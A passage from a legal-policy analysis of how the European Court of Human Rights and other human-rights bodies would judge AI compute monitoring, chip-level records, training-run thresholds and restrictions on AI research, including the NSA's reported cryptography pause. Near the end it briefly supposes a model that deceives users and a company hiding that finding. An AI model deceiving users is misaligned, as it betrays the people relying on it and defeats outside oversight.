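In *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights considered an anti-terrorism police unit that could, with a government minister's permission, secretly search homes, open post and record electronic communications. The Court found a violation of the right to privacy. Statewatch's *Hungarian legislation on secret anti-terrorist surveillance does not have sufficient safeguards* reproduces the Court's main reasons: the measures could reach virtually anyone in Hungary, the executive alone ordered them, and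 nobody assessed whether they were strictly necessary. The Court also wanted the unit to provide evidence for suspecting each individual target.

If that requirement applied to compute monitoring, a government could look at a developer's records only once it had evidence against the developer. General monitoring, which is meant to find out whether there are grounds for suspicion, would be unlawful.

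### *Big Brother Watch* and *Centrum för rättvisa*

In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state can search communications without a suspect. Journalists and rights groups had challenged British surveillance after Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, leaked details of it in 2013. British agencies were copying traffic from the cables that carry international internet communications and searching it. The Court held that states have a wide margin of appreciation in deciding whether to run such a system, but a narrower one in how they operate it. It found the requirement of reasonable suspicion "less germane" because bulk interception is meant to prevent threats rather than to investigate a known person.

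The Court divided bulk interception into four stages:

1. Agencies intercept communications, along with data about them such as sender and time, and initially keep them.
2. They search this material, mostly by computer, using selectors such as an email address or a more complex query.
3. Analysts examine what the search has selected.
4. Agencies keep the results and use them, which can include sharing them with others.

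Article 8 of the ECHR applies at every stage, but the interference grows with each one. Collecting messages and immediately discarding some of them is not a particularly serious interference. The need for safeguards is greatest when an analyst reads someone's messages or studies information about a particular person.

In place of the six *Weber* safeguards, the Court now asks whether national law clearly defines eight things:

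1. the grounds on which the state may authorise bulk interception;
2. the circumstances in which it may intercept an individual's communications;
3. how it grants authorisation;
4. how officials select, examine and use the material;
5. what precautions they take before giving the material to anyone else;
6. how long interception and storage may last, and when officials must erase or destroy the material;
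7. how an independent authority supervises all this, and what it can do about breaches;
8. how an independent body reviews compliance afterwards, and what powers it has if it finds a breach.

The Court weighs the eight criteria together, so strength in one can partly make up for weakness in another. For example, it was prepared to tolerate Britain's broad grounds for interception if the rest of the system was sound. It treated a few features as fundamental. A body independent of the executive, though not necessarily a court, must authorise the operation at the outset. Officials must assess necessity and proportionality at each stage, and there must be independent supervision and later review.

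The United Kingdom lost because a minister issued the warrants, applications did not list the categories of selectors, and staff could search for an identifiable person without prior internal approval. A good supervisor and a tribunal open to anyone who suspected interception did not make up for these flaws. According to the European Court of Human Rights' press release *UK surveillance regime* (2021), the judges unanimously found violations in bulk interception and in the separate system for getting data from phone and internet companies. By twelve votes to five, they found no violation of article 8 in how Britain requested intelligence from other countries.

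Sweden's system came much closer to passing. In *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*, decided the same day, the Court found three faults. Swedish law had no clear rule on destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data, no requirement to consider people's privacy before sending intelligence abroad, and no effective after-the-fact review (summarised in European Court of Human Rights and European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights, *Mass surveillance*, 2025). But Sweden had independent authorisation, and the Court thought most of the system stayed within what was necessary.

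### Identity checks and stored records

Cloud companies already hold the information that compute monitoring needs, so cases about requiring phone companies to keep records are often a closer match than cases about tapping cables.

The best precedent for identity checks is *Breyer v. Germany* (2020). German law made phone companies record the name, address, date of birth and number of anyone who used a prepaid SIM card. The Court found no violation, even though the law covered every customer and required no suspicion. The details were limited, only certain authorities could obtain them, and those authorities had to delete what they did not need. The Court also noted that European states had no common approach, which supported leaving the choice to Germany.

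The EU's Court of Justice, which is separate from the European Court of Human Rights, has taken a similar view of identity data. In a case about a stolen phone in Spain, it ruled that police may find out who owns a SIM card even when the crime is not serious. A rule that cloud companies must verify who rents their chips would therefore have a good chance of being upheld by both courts, as long as the companies recorded little more than the customer's identity.

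Records of customers' activity need much stronger protection. In *Škoberne v. Slovenia* (2024), phone companies had to keep everyone's traffic and location data for fourteen months, and police investigating bribery used court orders to obtain one man's data. The European Court of Human Rights still found a violation, because nothing in the law limited the storage to what its purpose required, and requiring court orders for access could not make up for that. The Court also found a violation in *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland* (2024), where the authorities had direct and unlimited access to such data without the companies' knowledge.

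The Court of Justice has repeatedly rejected general storage of traffic and location data as a way to fight crime. It allows such storage for national security if the threat is serious and "genuine and present or foreseeable", the storage order is limited in time, and a court or independent body can review it. These rulings interpret an EU directive on electronic communications, so they do not automatically cover rented computing power. If the court extended them to computing power, a government would have to show that an AI catastrophe was at least foreseeable. That would probably be easier to show for a cyberattack than for loss of control.

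### Encryption and monitoring built into chips

*Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) raises the hardest questions for on-chip monitoring. Russia required messaging services to store all messages for six months and data about them for a year, and to help the security services decrypt them. Telegram, which Anton Podchasov used, was ordered to hand over information for decrypting certain users' messages. The Court accepted that Telegram could not do this for a few people without weakening encryption for everybody, and it found the requirement disproportionate. EU Reporter's *European Court of Human Rights bans weakening of secure end-to-end encryption* adds that the Court was worried about criminals exploiting such back doors and thought there were other ways to monitor encrypted communications.

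An on-chip record need not decrypt anything. Shavit's snapshots could be short digital fingerprints, from which nobody could reconstruct the model. That makes the design far less intrusive than the Russian law. But every chip of its type would run the same built-in software, including chips owned by people who had done nothing wrong, and a flaw in that software could let an attacker into all of them. A government would need evidence that its design did not make computers generally less secure, and would be wise to let outside experts try to break the design before making it compulsory.

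A fingerprint might also count as an interference by itself. In *Big Brother Watch*, the European Court of Human Rights repeated that storing data about someone's private life is an interference, even if the data are coded and only a few people can interpret them. But an applicant would find it hard to show that a fingerprint of model weights concerned their private life or correspondence.

### Rulings from 2025 and 2026

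The European Court of Human Rights' *Ships Waste Oil Collector B.V. and Others v. the Netherlands* (2025) is the most useful recent judgment on sharing data. Dutch environmental investigators suspected a company that collected waste from ships in Rotterdam of forgery and illegally disposing of polluted waste, and a judge let them tap its phones. They also heard what sounded like price-fixing, and a public prosecutor let them pass those conversations to the competition authority, which could not legally tap phones itself. The authority fined one of the companies involved €834,000, although investigators had never suspected that company of a crime.

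The Court treated the transfer as a separate interference that needed its own justification. It set four minimum conditions for giving intercepted material to another law enforcement authority. The state must have collected the material lawfully, and the law must specify when officials may transfer it. There must be rules on how the recipient stores, uses, passes on and destroys it, and a court or other independent body must be able to review the transfer. The Netherlands met all four conditions. The prosecutor had written little more than "for approval" on some of the authorisations, but the Dutch courts had later examined the transfers thoroughly.

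The judgment also changes how *Bernh Larsen* applies to AI companies. The Court had said in that case that states have a wider margin of appreciation when a measure is aimed at companies. It now holds that the margin depends on the content of the data, not on whether the claimant is a company. Business data still get less protection than intimate data, but the minimum safeguards are in principle the same for everyone.

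In *Italgomme Pineta Trasporti and Others v. Italy* (2025), the Court found a violation because Italian law gave tax officials almost unlimited discretion to enter business premises and copy documents. In *Ferrieri and Bonassisa v. Italy* (January 2026), which Isola (2026) calls notable, it found another violation over tax officials' access to bank data. An AI inspection law that merely allowed officials to "enter and examine" data centres would probably fail because it too would give them almost unlimited discretion.

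Bulgaria lost two cases at the European Court of Human Rights in 2026. Vassileva (2026) reports that in *Green Alliance v. Bulgaria* the Court unanimously condemned a law allowing the secret services to place undercover agents inside organisations and the liberal professions, because it had no effective guarantees against arbitrary use. The ruling would be a serious obstacle to planting an informer in an AI laboratory without detailed rules. In *Kanev and Bulgarian Helsinki Committee v. Bulgaria* (2026), the national security agency had refused to disclose whether it held any information on the applicants, and the Court again found the safeguards too weak. An AI agency could face a similar complaint if it refused to tell researchers whether it kept files on them.

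### Intercepted messages and computing records

General compute monitoring resembles bulk interception of messages in some respects. It covers many people whom nobody suspects, in the hope of finding a few who are dangerous, and records that look harmless individually may reveal a lot in combination. A cloud company's logs could show that a biologist had started renting chips every night, that two laboratories were sharing an account, or that a start-up had stopped work on its main product. The Court found in *Big Brother Watch* that data about communications can be as revealing as their contents, and it applied the same safeguards to both.

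Most computing records are still less intimate than private messages. From a bill for 3,000 chips over two months, the state can learn a good deal about a company's plans but almost nothing about anyone's health, friendships or beliefs. After *Ships Waste*, the state has a wider margin of appreciation for this reason.

The state also has less reason to keep compute monitoring secret. A terrorist who knows about a phone tap will stop using the phone, but a developer cannot easily train a very large model without a lot of computing power. A government can publish its thresholds, tell customers what their provider reports about them and let them correct mistakes. The Court relaxes the foreseeability rule for secret surveillance because people cannot expect to know when someone is listening, and that reason would not justify relaxing it for an open reporting duty.

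Monitoring raises greater privacy concerns when it reaches the contents of a computer that is answering users' questions. The computer handles millions of conversations, some of them about illness, sex or crime, and an inspector who copied its memory to check whether it was secretly training a model might collect those conversations as well. They are private messages in the ordinary sense, so the state would need the full set of *Big Brother Watch* safeguards and quite possibly a judge's approval. A well-designed scheme would avoid this problem by measuring how much computing a machine does without looking at what it processes.

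### One reporting scheme against the eight safeguards

Suppose a European country passes the following law. Cloud companies must verify the identity of customers who rent more than a set number of chips. Every month they must send a national AI agency the customer's name, the number of chips and the hours used. The agency's software looks for signs of an undeclared training run above 10²⁵ operations. Its analysts examine flagged accounts and can demand technical logs. The agency keeps the records and may share them with "relevant partners". The law contains no other rules on how the agency works.

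| Stage | Main safeguards | What the law still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | 1, 2, 3 | A defined danger, a limit on who must report, independent authorisation |
| Automated screening | 3, 4 | Approved categories of search criteria; recorded reasons for searching for a named person |
| Human examination | 4 | Grounds for opening an account; stricter rules for logs and confidential material |
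| Retention | 6 | Time limits and a duty to delete |
| Sharing | 5 | Named recipients, permitted purposes, conditions on further use |
| Every stage | 7, 8 | An independent supervisor, later review, a binding remedy |

At the collection stage, companies and customers can at least tell from the threshold whom the law covers. The law should also name the danger, such as an undeclared model that could help someone carry out a large cyberattack. It is less clear whether collection needs independent authorisation. In *Breyer*, the statute imposed the duty to store identity details, and nobody had to approve each instance. Monthly usage records reveal more than identity details, so it would be safer for a body outside the executive to approve the collection and periodically renew its approval. That body would have to know the purpose and which companies were reporting, just as the body that authorises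 interception must know which cables the agencies will tap.

Automated screening is a fairly light interference if the software discards ordinary accounts quickly. The software will make mistakes, because a climate simulation or a popular chatbot can use as many chips as a training run. The British and Dutch governments told the Court that having to justify every search term in advance would seriously weaken bulk interception. The Court accepted that listing every term might not be feasible, but required the authorisation to identify the categories of terms. An AI agency could list categories such as total chip-hours or a sudden move between providers. To search for a particular scientist by name, it would need to record its reasons and get prior internal approval.

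Human examination needs the strictest rules. The agency should first ask the customer for an explanation, which is less intrusive than demanding logs and will often settle the matter. If it demands logs, it should show the cloud company its authorisation, since *Zakharov* treats this as an important protection against abuse. Some customers will be newspapers, and under *Big Brother Watch* a judge or similar independent body must approve any search aimed at a journalist and any decision to keep confidential journalistic material that officials find by accident.

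The scheme clearly fails on retention. *Zakharov* rejected even six months' automatic storage of plainly irrelevant data, and Sweden lost partly because it had no clear rule for destroying material that contained no personal data. Purely commercial records therefore need a deletion rule too. If the agency can recognise a hidden run only by comparing records over a year or more, that could justify keeping each account's totals for a year, but not the detailed logs of customers it has already cleared.

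It fails on sharing too, because "relevant partners" could include the tax office, the immigration police or a foreign intelligence service. The four *Ships Waste* conditions were written for intercepted material, but they would be a sensible model for domestic transfers. Before sending bulk material abroad, a state must also ensure that the recipient will store it securely and restrict further disclosure, and an independent body must control the transfers. The people whose records reach the agency may live in other countries, which raises separate questions about the treaty's territorial scope.

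The agency also needs a supervisor that can see its records at every stage and order it to stop. Customers should be able to complain to an independent body that can order unlawfully held data deleted. With these additions, the scheme would probably survive a challenge at the European Court of Human Rights, and none of them would make it noticeably worse at finding large training runs.

### Whether procedure is enough

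In *National Security as Exception*, Duroy and Scheinin (2026) think this kind of audit is too lenient on governments. They argue that the Court has given up a structured proportionality test for mass surveillance and now mainly checks whether the right procedures exist, which in effect makes national security an exception to the right to privacy instead of a reason that a state must justify. They also suspect a double standard, since the Court has trusted western European governments more than others.

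In 2015, the SURVEILLE research project had experts score surveillance technologies in specific situations. They gave mass surveillance at best a medium score for usefulness and rated its intrusion on rights as extremely high. The eight safeguards do not require that surveillance work. A compute monitoring scheme could therefore have an excellent supervisor and strict deletion rules, and still miss every dangerous model because developers had learned to train them with less computing power.

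The criticism is persuasive on this point, though the procedural test has had some force, since Britain and Sweden both lost under it. The Court also expects officials to assess necessity and proportionality at each stage, and an honest assessment would have to consider whether the monitoring finds anything. Duroy and Scheinin see *Podchasov* as a better model because they read it as protecting a core of privacy that states can never override on security grounds. They admit that it may remain an isolated ruling against Russia unless the Court applies the same reasoning to a western European state.

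Civil society groups had already proposed a stricter test in the *International Principles on the Application of Human Rights to Communications Surveillance* (2013), usually called the Necessary and Proportionate Principles. The thirteen principles came out of meetings of privacy and security experts, and Access Now, EFF and Privacy International led the drafting. More than 400 organisations have endorsed the principles, but they do not bind any state.

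Under the Principles, a state must show a high probability of a serious crime or specific threat, and a high probability that surveillance will produce relevant evidence. It must also have exhausted less invasive methods. General compute monitoring could hardly meet these conditions, because it starts without a specific threat. The Principles also oppose making hardware and software vendors build monitoring into their products, which would seem to rule out compulsory on-chip records. A government could answer that the Principles cover communications, and that a count of chip-hours is not one. That answer is reasonable for a monthly total but weak for technical logs that contain users' messages.

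### How the threshold changes who is watched

The choice of threshold may matter more to privacy than any of the eight safeguards. The number of chips that a training run needs is:

chips = total operations / (operations per second per chip × seconds of training)

The table below uses an illustrative speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for each chip. Real speeds vary with the chip and how well the developer uses it. At this speed, one chip completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The last column uses an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour per chip.

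| Size of run (operations) | Chips needed for 100 days | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | about 29,000 | $139 million |
| 10²⁵ | about 2,900 | $14 million |
| 10²⁴ | about 290 | $1.4 million |
| 10²³ | about 29 | $139,000 |
| 10²² | about 3 | $14,000 |

With a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the law covers large companies that have lawyers and mostly hold business data. At 10²³, it also covers university groups and small start-ups. A single server with eight of these chips could complete a 10²³ run in about a year, and that server might be in someone's home. At 10²², a determined hobbyist could cross the threshold for the price of a used car. Monitoring at that level would cover people's homes and private interests, where the Court gives states much less latitude.

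There are serious reasons to lower the threshold. A fixed one becomes outdated, and a developer could split a 10²⁶ run among ten cloud companies, each seeing only 10²⁵. An agency can address splitting by lowering the reporting threshold for every company or by combining their records. Combining records is probably less intrusive if the agency collects only large customers' totals, because this keeps small customers out of the system.

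Some campaigners would set the threshold much lower. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects advanced AI to cause human extinction unless governments stop it, published a draft treaty. It would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips. At the illustrative speed, sixteen chips would need about six months for a run of 10²³ operations. OpenAI used roughly three times that many operations to train GPT-3, a 2020 model far weaker than today's leading models. A government defending such a threshold would have to show that new training methods had made runs of this size dangerous.

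The revoked US executive order of 2023 set its general threshold at 10²⁶ operations but used 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, where a small model might do unusual harm. A European court would find that easier to accept than a general threshold of 10²³, because it leaves most small laboratories alone. But the agency would need to know what kind of data a customer is using. A declaration by the customer would be the least intrusive way to find out, but also the easiest to falsify.

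## Limits on AI research and publication

Controls on computing power do little to stop researchers who find ways to train a dangerous model with less of it. Some proposals would therefore restrict AI research directly. No human rights court or treaty body has ruled on such a restriction, and the closest precedents concern Turkish professors, a British spy's memoirs and research on a bird flu virus.

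### Scientific freedom and its limits

Article 15(3) of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights protects the freedom of scientific research. Under the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25* (2020), researchers may choose their aims and methods, work with colleagues abroad, and share data and analysis with policymakers and, where possible, the public. They may also question the ethics of a project and withdraw from it, which would protect an engineer who refused to work on a model for safety reasons.

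Article 4 allows limits that promote the general welfare. The Committee interprets it as also requiring that limits meet the usual tests of necessity and proportionality and leave the core of the right intact. States have a particularly heavy burden of justification when they limit the content of research. A rule on how a laboratory secures its model weights should therefore be easier to defend than a rule on which questions its staff may study.

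The Committee also endorses the precautionary principle, which expects states to act without waiting for full scientific certainty when an action or policy could cause unacceptable harm. Unacceptable harm includes harm that threatens human life, is serious and effectively irreversible, or is unfair to present or future generations. An AI catastrophe could easily fit all three descriptions.

The Committee accepts that precaution is controversial when states apply it to research itself, and a precautionary limit still has to satisfy article 4. In disputed cases, it wants the public to learn about the risks and decide, through informed debate, whether to accept them. That could work for a general question, such as whether to allow experiments with self-improving AI, but it works badly when the details of a method are dangerous, because officials can't explain exactly what they want to suppress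 without revealing it. They can still publish the category of research, the harm they fear and their reasons for linking the two.

Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann point out in *Innovating in uncharted terrain* that the general comment is not binding, so its influence depends on how legitimate states and courts consider it. Since the United States has not joined the covenant, an American researcher would have to rely on the ICCPR's article on expression, which fits a ban on publishing better than a ban on experiments.

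### Academic freedom at the European Court

The European Court of Human Rights has developed protection for academics under article 10 of the ECHR, largely in cases against Turkey. In *Sorguç v. Turkey* (2009), a lecturer in construction management handed out a conference paper criticising how universities selected assistant professors. A colleague whom the paper did not name sued for defamation and won damages. The European Court found a violation and described academic freedom as including the freedom to criticise one's own institution and to "distribute knowledge and truth without restriction".

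*Mustafa Erdoğan and Others v. Turkey* (2014) concerned a law professor who had written a harsh article about the Constitutional Court's decision to dissolve a political party. Judges of that court sued him successfully. The European Court again found a violation, and held that academics may express controversial or unpopular views within their field of expertise. In *Kula v. Turkey* (2018), a university had reprimanded a professor for travelling without permission to another city to appear on television. The European Court thought that even this small penalty could discourage him from speaking, and that the Turkish courts had not given adequate reasons for upholding it.

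These cases would help an AI researcher who lost a job or grant for warning that a company's model was unsafe, or for arguing that the danger was exaggerated. They help much less with a dangerous discovery, because the Turkish academics had offended people or broken an administrative rule, and nobody suggested that a reader could use their work to hurt anyone. The phrase "without restriction" can't be taken literally, since article 10 itself allows restrictions. The Court's statement in *Aksu v. Turkey* (2012) is more useful, since it said it would carefully scrutinise limits on academics' freedom to carry out research as well as to publish it.

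### Six kinds of restriction

A government worried about a line of research has milder options than a ban. The table lists options roughly from least to most severe, and the last column is a prediction based on the cases and general comments.

| Restriction | Example | What the researcher can still do | What the state would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding condition | US pause on funding for certain virus experiments, 2014–2017 | Use other money | A reasonable safety purpose |
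| Reporting duty | Telling a regulator about a dangerous result | Continue and publish | Limits on who sees the report |
| Delayed publication | Withholding a software flaw until users can install a fix | Publish later | A specific risk and an end date |
| Review before publication | US secrecy orders on patent applications | Publish if officials agree | Narrow criteria, a deadline and an appeal |
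| Ban on publishing | US law on nuclear weapons design | Work in private | Strong evidence that this publication would cause serious harm |
| Ban on the work | Proposed bans on research towards superintelligence | Study something else | Strong evidence, and reasons why controlling publication is not enough |

Which restrictions are most severe can depend on the details. A funding condition is mild if researchers have other sources of money, but it could end a field that the state funds almost entirely. A review with no deadline may be worse than a six-month delay, because the researcher cannot plan around it. A year's delay does little harm in some sciences but could make a machine learning paper worthless.

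A ban on research is the most severe restriction because it also prevents publication. Yet it may be easier to defend at the European Court than a ban on publishing, since the ECHR has no article on science and the Court's strictest rules protect expression. A government should not face an easier test because it stopped the research before there was anything to publish. The Court could avoid that result by treating research as preparation for expression, as it does when journalists gather information.

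### Why courts are strict about prior restraint

A prior restraint is a ban on speech before it happens. The European Court's leading case is *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991). Peter Wright, a retired officer of the British security service MI5, had written a memoir, *Spycatcher*. In June 1986 the two newspapers reported some of its allegations, and the government obtained injunctions against further reports until the courts had decided the case. The book came out in the United States in July 1987 and travellers brought copies back to Britain, but the House of Lords kept the injunctions in force until October 1988.

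By fourteen votes to ten, the European Court accepted the injunctions up to 30 July 1987, when the Lords renewed them. It unanimously rejected their continuation after that date because the book was no longer secret. It held that the ECHR does not prohibit prior restraints, but that their dangers call for "the most careful scrutiny", especially for news, which can lose all its value if a court delays it even briefly.

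Bans before publication also call for strict review because officials have to predict a paper's effects, and the public can't check the prediction when nobody else has read the paper. Refusing publication is also easy for officials, whereas prosecuting the author afterward would require them to prove their case in court. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), the European Court required laws on prior restraint to keep bans narrow and provide effective judicial review. A Turkish court had blocked all of Google Sites because of one page insulting the country's founder, and Yıldırım lost access to an unrelated site with his academic work.

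Prior restraint makes the most sense for dangerous research, because punishing someone for publishing a recipe for a virus does not remove it from other people's computers. Under the *Spycatcher* reasoning, the state's case is strongest while the information is still secret, and it loses most of that case once somebody else has published.

### Ron Fouchier's export licence

In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam announced at a conference in Malta that his team had produced an H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets. A ferret's airways resemble a human's, and H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Fouchier wanted to publish the work in the American journal *Science*.

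The US government's biosecurity advisers recommended in December that the paper appear without the details needed to repeat the experiment. They changed their minds the following March, after seeing a revised version and hearing how hard it would be to give the missing details only to scientists who needed them. The American debate surprised the Dutch government, according to a timeline published by UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office. Dutch officials thought an export licence was their only instrument. They relied on EU rules for dual-use items, meaning goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, and treated sending the manuscript abroad as an export.

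Scientists complained of censorship, and Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export licence. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) notes that publishing without one could have brought up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. Fouchier applied under protest, the government granted the licence in April 2012, and *Science* published the paper in June.

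Erasmus went to court anyway to challenge the principle. The EU rules exempt information already in the public domain and basic scientific research, defined as work not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim. Fouchier argued that the study was basic research into how H5N1 could spread between mammals and that the methods were well known. In September 2013 the District Court of North Holland ruled for the government. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reports that the court considered making the virus airborne "a practical goal". The judges also held that courts should interpret the exemptions strictly and that scientists have no right to decide whether their own work is basic research.

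In mid-2015 the Court of Appeal in Amsterdam annulled that judgment. According to Arms Control Law, the appeal court held that there was nothing left for the lower court to decide, because Erasmus had applied for a licence and received it. The case therefore left no binding ruling on whether a state may require a licence for a scientific paper, and it never reached the European Court of Human Rights.

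The government's case was quite strong on legality, because the EU's list of controlled items covered dangerous bird flu viruses and the technology for producing them. The government could also describe a specific harm. The burden turned out to be small, since the paper appeared in full after a short delay, although the threat of prison was serious. The licensing process is harder to defend. Export officials are used to judging shipments rather than research, and a scientist waiting for their decision would reasonably want to know what evidence they needed and how long they could take.

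The 2013 reasoning would be far more restrictive if a government applied it to AI. Most machine learning papers have a practical goal, such as making a model more accurate or cheaper to train, so few would qualify as basic research. A government that added training methods to its export list could require licences for most of the field's work without passing a law about AI research.

### The NSA's request to pause cryptography research

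The US government has apparently found an even more informal method. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and had reported them to the government. They described no immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

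The New York Times had reported two days earlier that both companies had paused such research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking agency. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, adds that Google also paused and that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether every company had complied. The joint statement did not mention a pause. The companies announced that they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

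Whether a request can be an interference depends mostly on what happens to someone who refuses. In *Wille v. Liechtenstein* (1999), a senior judge gave a lecture at a research institute about the powers of the Constitutional Court. The country's prince disagreed and wrote to him that he would not appoint him to public office again. The letter contained no order, but the European Court treated it as an interference because it punished the judge for the lecture and would discourage him from giving another. The US Supreme Court drew a similar line in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), holding that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them into suppressing speech.

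There is no public evidence that the NSA threatened anyone. But in June the Commerce Department had sent Anthropic a letter that forced it to switch off two models, and VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several other models, in what can look "like a secret regulatory regime". A company might therefore expect trouble if it refused the request. However, the companies took the problem to the government themselves, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work is done. If the companies agreed freely, the request did not restrict their rights.

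A cryptographer who had to abandon a paper because the NSA pressured their employer has lost an opportunity to publish, even if the company agreed to the pause. Proving that the government caused this would be difficult, since employers may also drop projects for their own reasons. On the reported facts, the pause is probably an interference with the expression of researchers who had planned to publish, but a court would want to see the messages between the agency and the companies. The US has not accepted the ICCPR's complaints procedure, so the Human Rights Committee could raise the matter only when it reviews the government's periodic report.

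If the request is an interference, it currently fails the legality test because nobody has identified a public law that authorizes it. Reuters could not establish whether the government intends formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The NSA's proposals reportedly include requiring security clearances for sensitive work and letting the agency see any significant finding first. One source said the government could classify some foreign cryptographers' work, leaving them unable to read it themselves.

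The government has a much better case on the aim and the evidence, because the weaknesses are real and broken encryption could expose hospitals, banks and military communications to attack. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts that researchers should coordinate with the government before they disclose a discovery that threatens systems in use, but it objects to slowing the discovery itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed, and mathematical discoveries are unlikely to stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument is standard in the field.

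This distinction between disclosure and discovery is essentially the necessity test. The companies already delay publication temporarily and store their findings securely, and the government would have to explain why these milder measures are not enough. Its best argument is the risk of theft, since intelligence officials reportedly fear that China could steal unfinished work from the laboratories. A pause in research would remove that risk because there would be no new results to steal. The case for a pause would be strongest if it were short and lasted only while banks and governments replaced the weak systems. The two companies expect to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027.

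An open-ended pause is much harder to justify. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert quoted by Geo News, thinks foreign companies will do the research: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." According to the companies, two rivals found weaknesses separately within months, which supports his view. The pause would also delay testing of the systems meant to replace the old ones. The NSA is poorly placed to judge whether a pause is needed, because an agency that breaks codes benefits from knowing about weaknesses that others do not. An independent body should at least review its decisions.

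### A ban on making AI cheaper or more capable

The most ambitious proposal to restrict AI research is the draft treaty in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also restrict research that materially advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, such as work on better training methods for general-purpose models, ways to train a model across scattered computers, and more efficient AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

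The treaty's technical body would classify restricted research as controlled, which governments would monitor, or prohibited. Governments could not assist or encourage prohibited research, including by teaching or publishing it, and would have to penalise people who conducted it.

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but argue that a limit on computing power would not stay effective without them. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations now would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and the treaty would let anyone train it without approval. Training it on sixteen Nvidia H100 chips would then take about a week instead of about two years. A sudden breakthrough could speed up this decline. They cite another estimate that the transformer,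 the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

A treaty that capped training would, in one respect, strengthen the case that a research ban is necessary. A paper on efficient training has only a remote connection to a catastrophe if anyone may train a model of any size, but it could directly undermine a cap. A country that banned the research without limiting computing power would achieve little, because companies could still build stronger models by making them larger.

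The draft has trouble meeting the legality test because researchers often cannot know in advance whether an idea will "materially" improve a model, and the technical body could change the definition. Researchers could ask the body for clarification, which helps, but penalties could include prison. A domestic law would need a published list of prohibited methods, binding answers to researchers' questions and protection for people who make accidental discoveries. It should also leave out the word "encourage", which could cover an article arguing that the ban was a mistake. Any restriction on teaching should likewise be narrow enough to let lecturers explain methods already in textbooks.

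Enforcing these limits would burden rights further. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models took computing power equivalent to fewer than eight H100s. Governments could not reliably find every cluster that small, so they would have to monitor people. Scher's 28 methods include advance registration of research plans, review before publication, monitoring software on researchers' work devices, interviews, lie detection and sting operations. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Scher also warns that bad actors could use some of these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

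One method in the same paper looks like a less restrictive alternative. Inspectors could review the code of large training runs and reject those that used new methods. Researchers could still develop and discuss an idea, but nobody could apply it on a monitored cluster. However, the owner of a secret data centre could use any published idea without an inspector noticing. A government defending a full ban would therefore need evidence that secret data centres were a real threat and that it could not find them in time.

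On present evidence, the full ban would probably fail. It severely restricts expression and research for a large group of people over a danger that experts disagree about. A ban limited to a few specified methods for evading an existing training cap would be much more likely to pass. If the evidence that people could lose control of AI became as strong as the evidence that H5N1 kills people, the broader ban would be worth reconsidering.

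### Dangerous knowledge and outside scrutiny

An "information hazard", a term coined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the risk that spreading true information will cause harm. The risk is greater when many people can release the information independently. Suppose ten researchers discover the same dangerous method, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This is a good reason to have someone other than the author review a small number of dangerous papers.

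Reviewers also make the mistake of blocking research they should allow. An official who approves a paper that leads to an attack may lose their career, but nobody will blame them for a discovery that never happened. Safety research is also hard to separate from research that makes AI more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the technique to make AI follow human intentions, and it then helped turn language models into popular commercial chatbots. If a reviewer had blocked the technique because it made AI more capable, safety researchers would have lost one of their main methods of the following years.

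Secrecy also weakens the evidence for the restriction. If only AI companies and intelligence agencies may study the most dangerous abilities, judges have to rely on people with a financial or institutional interest in the findings. If a company found that its model deceives users, it could hide the finding by calling it hazardous. Outside researchers who test safeguards have a particularly strong claim to publish, even though describing a weakness can help an attacker.

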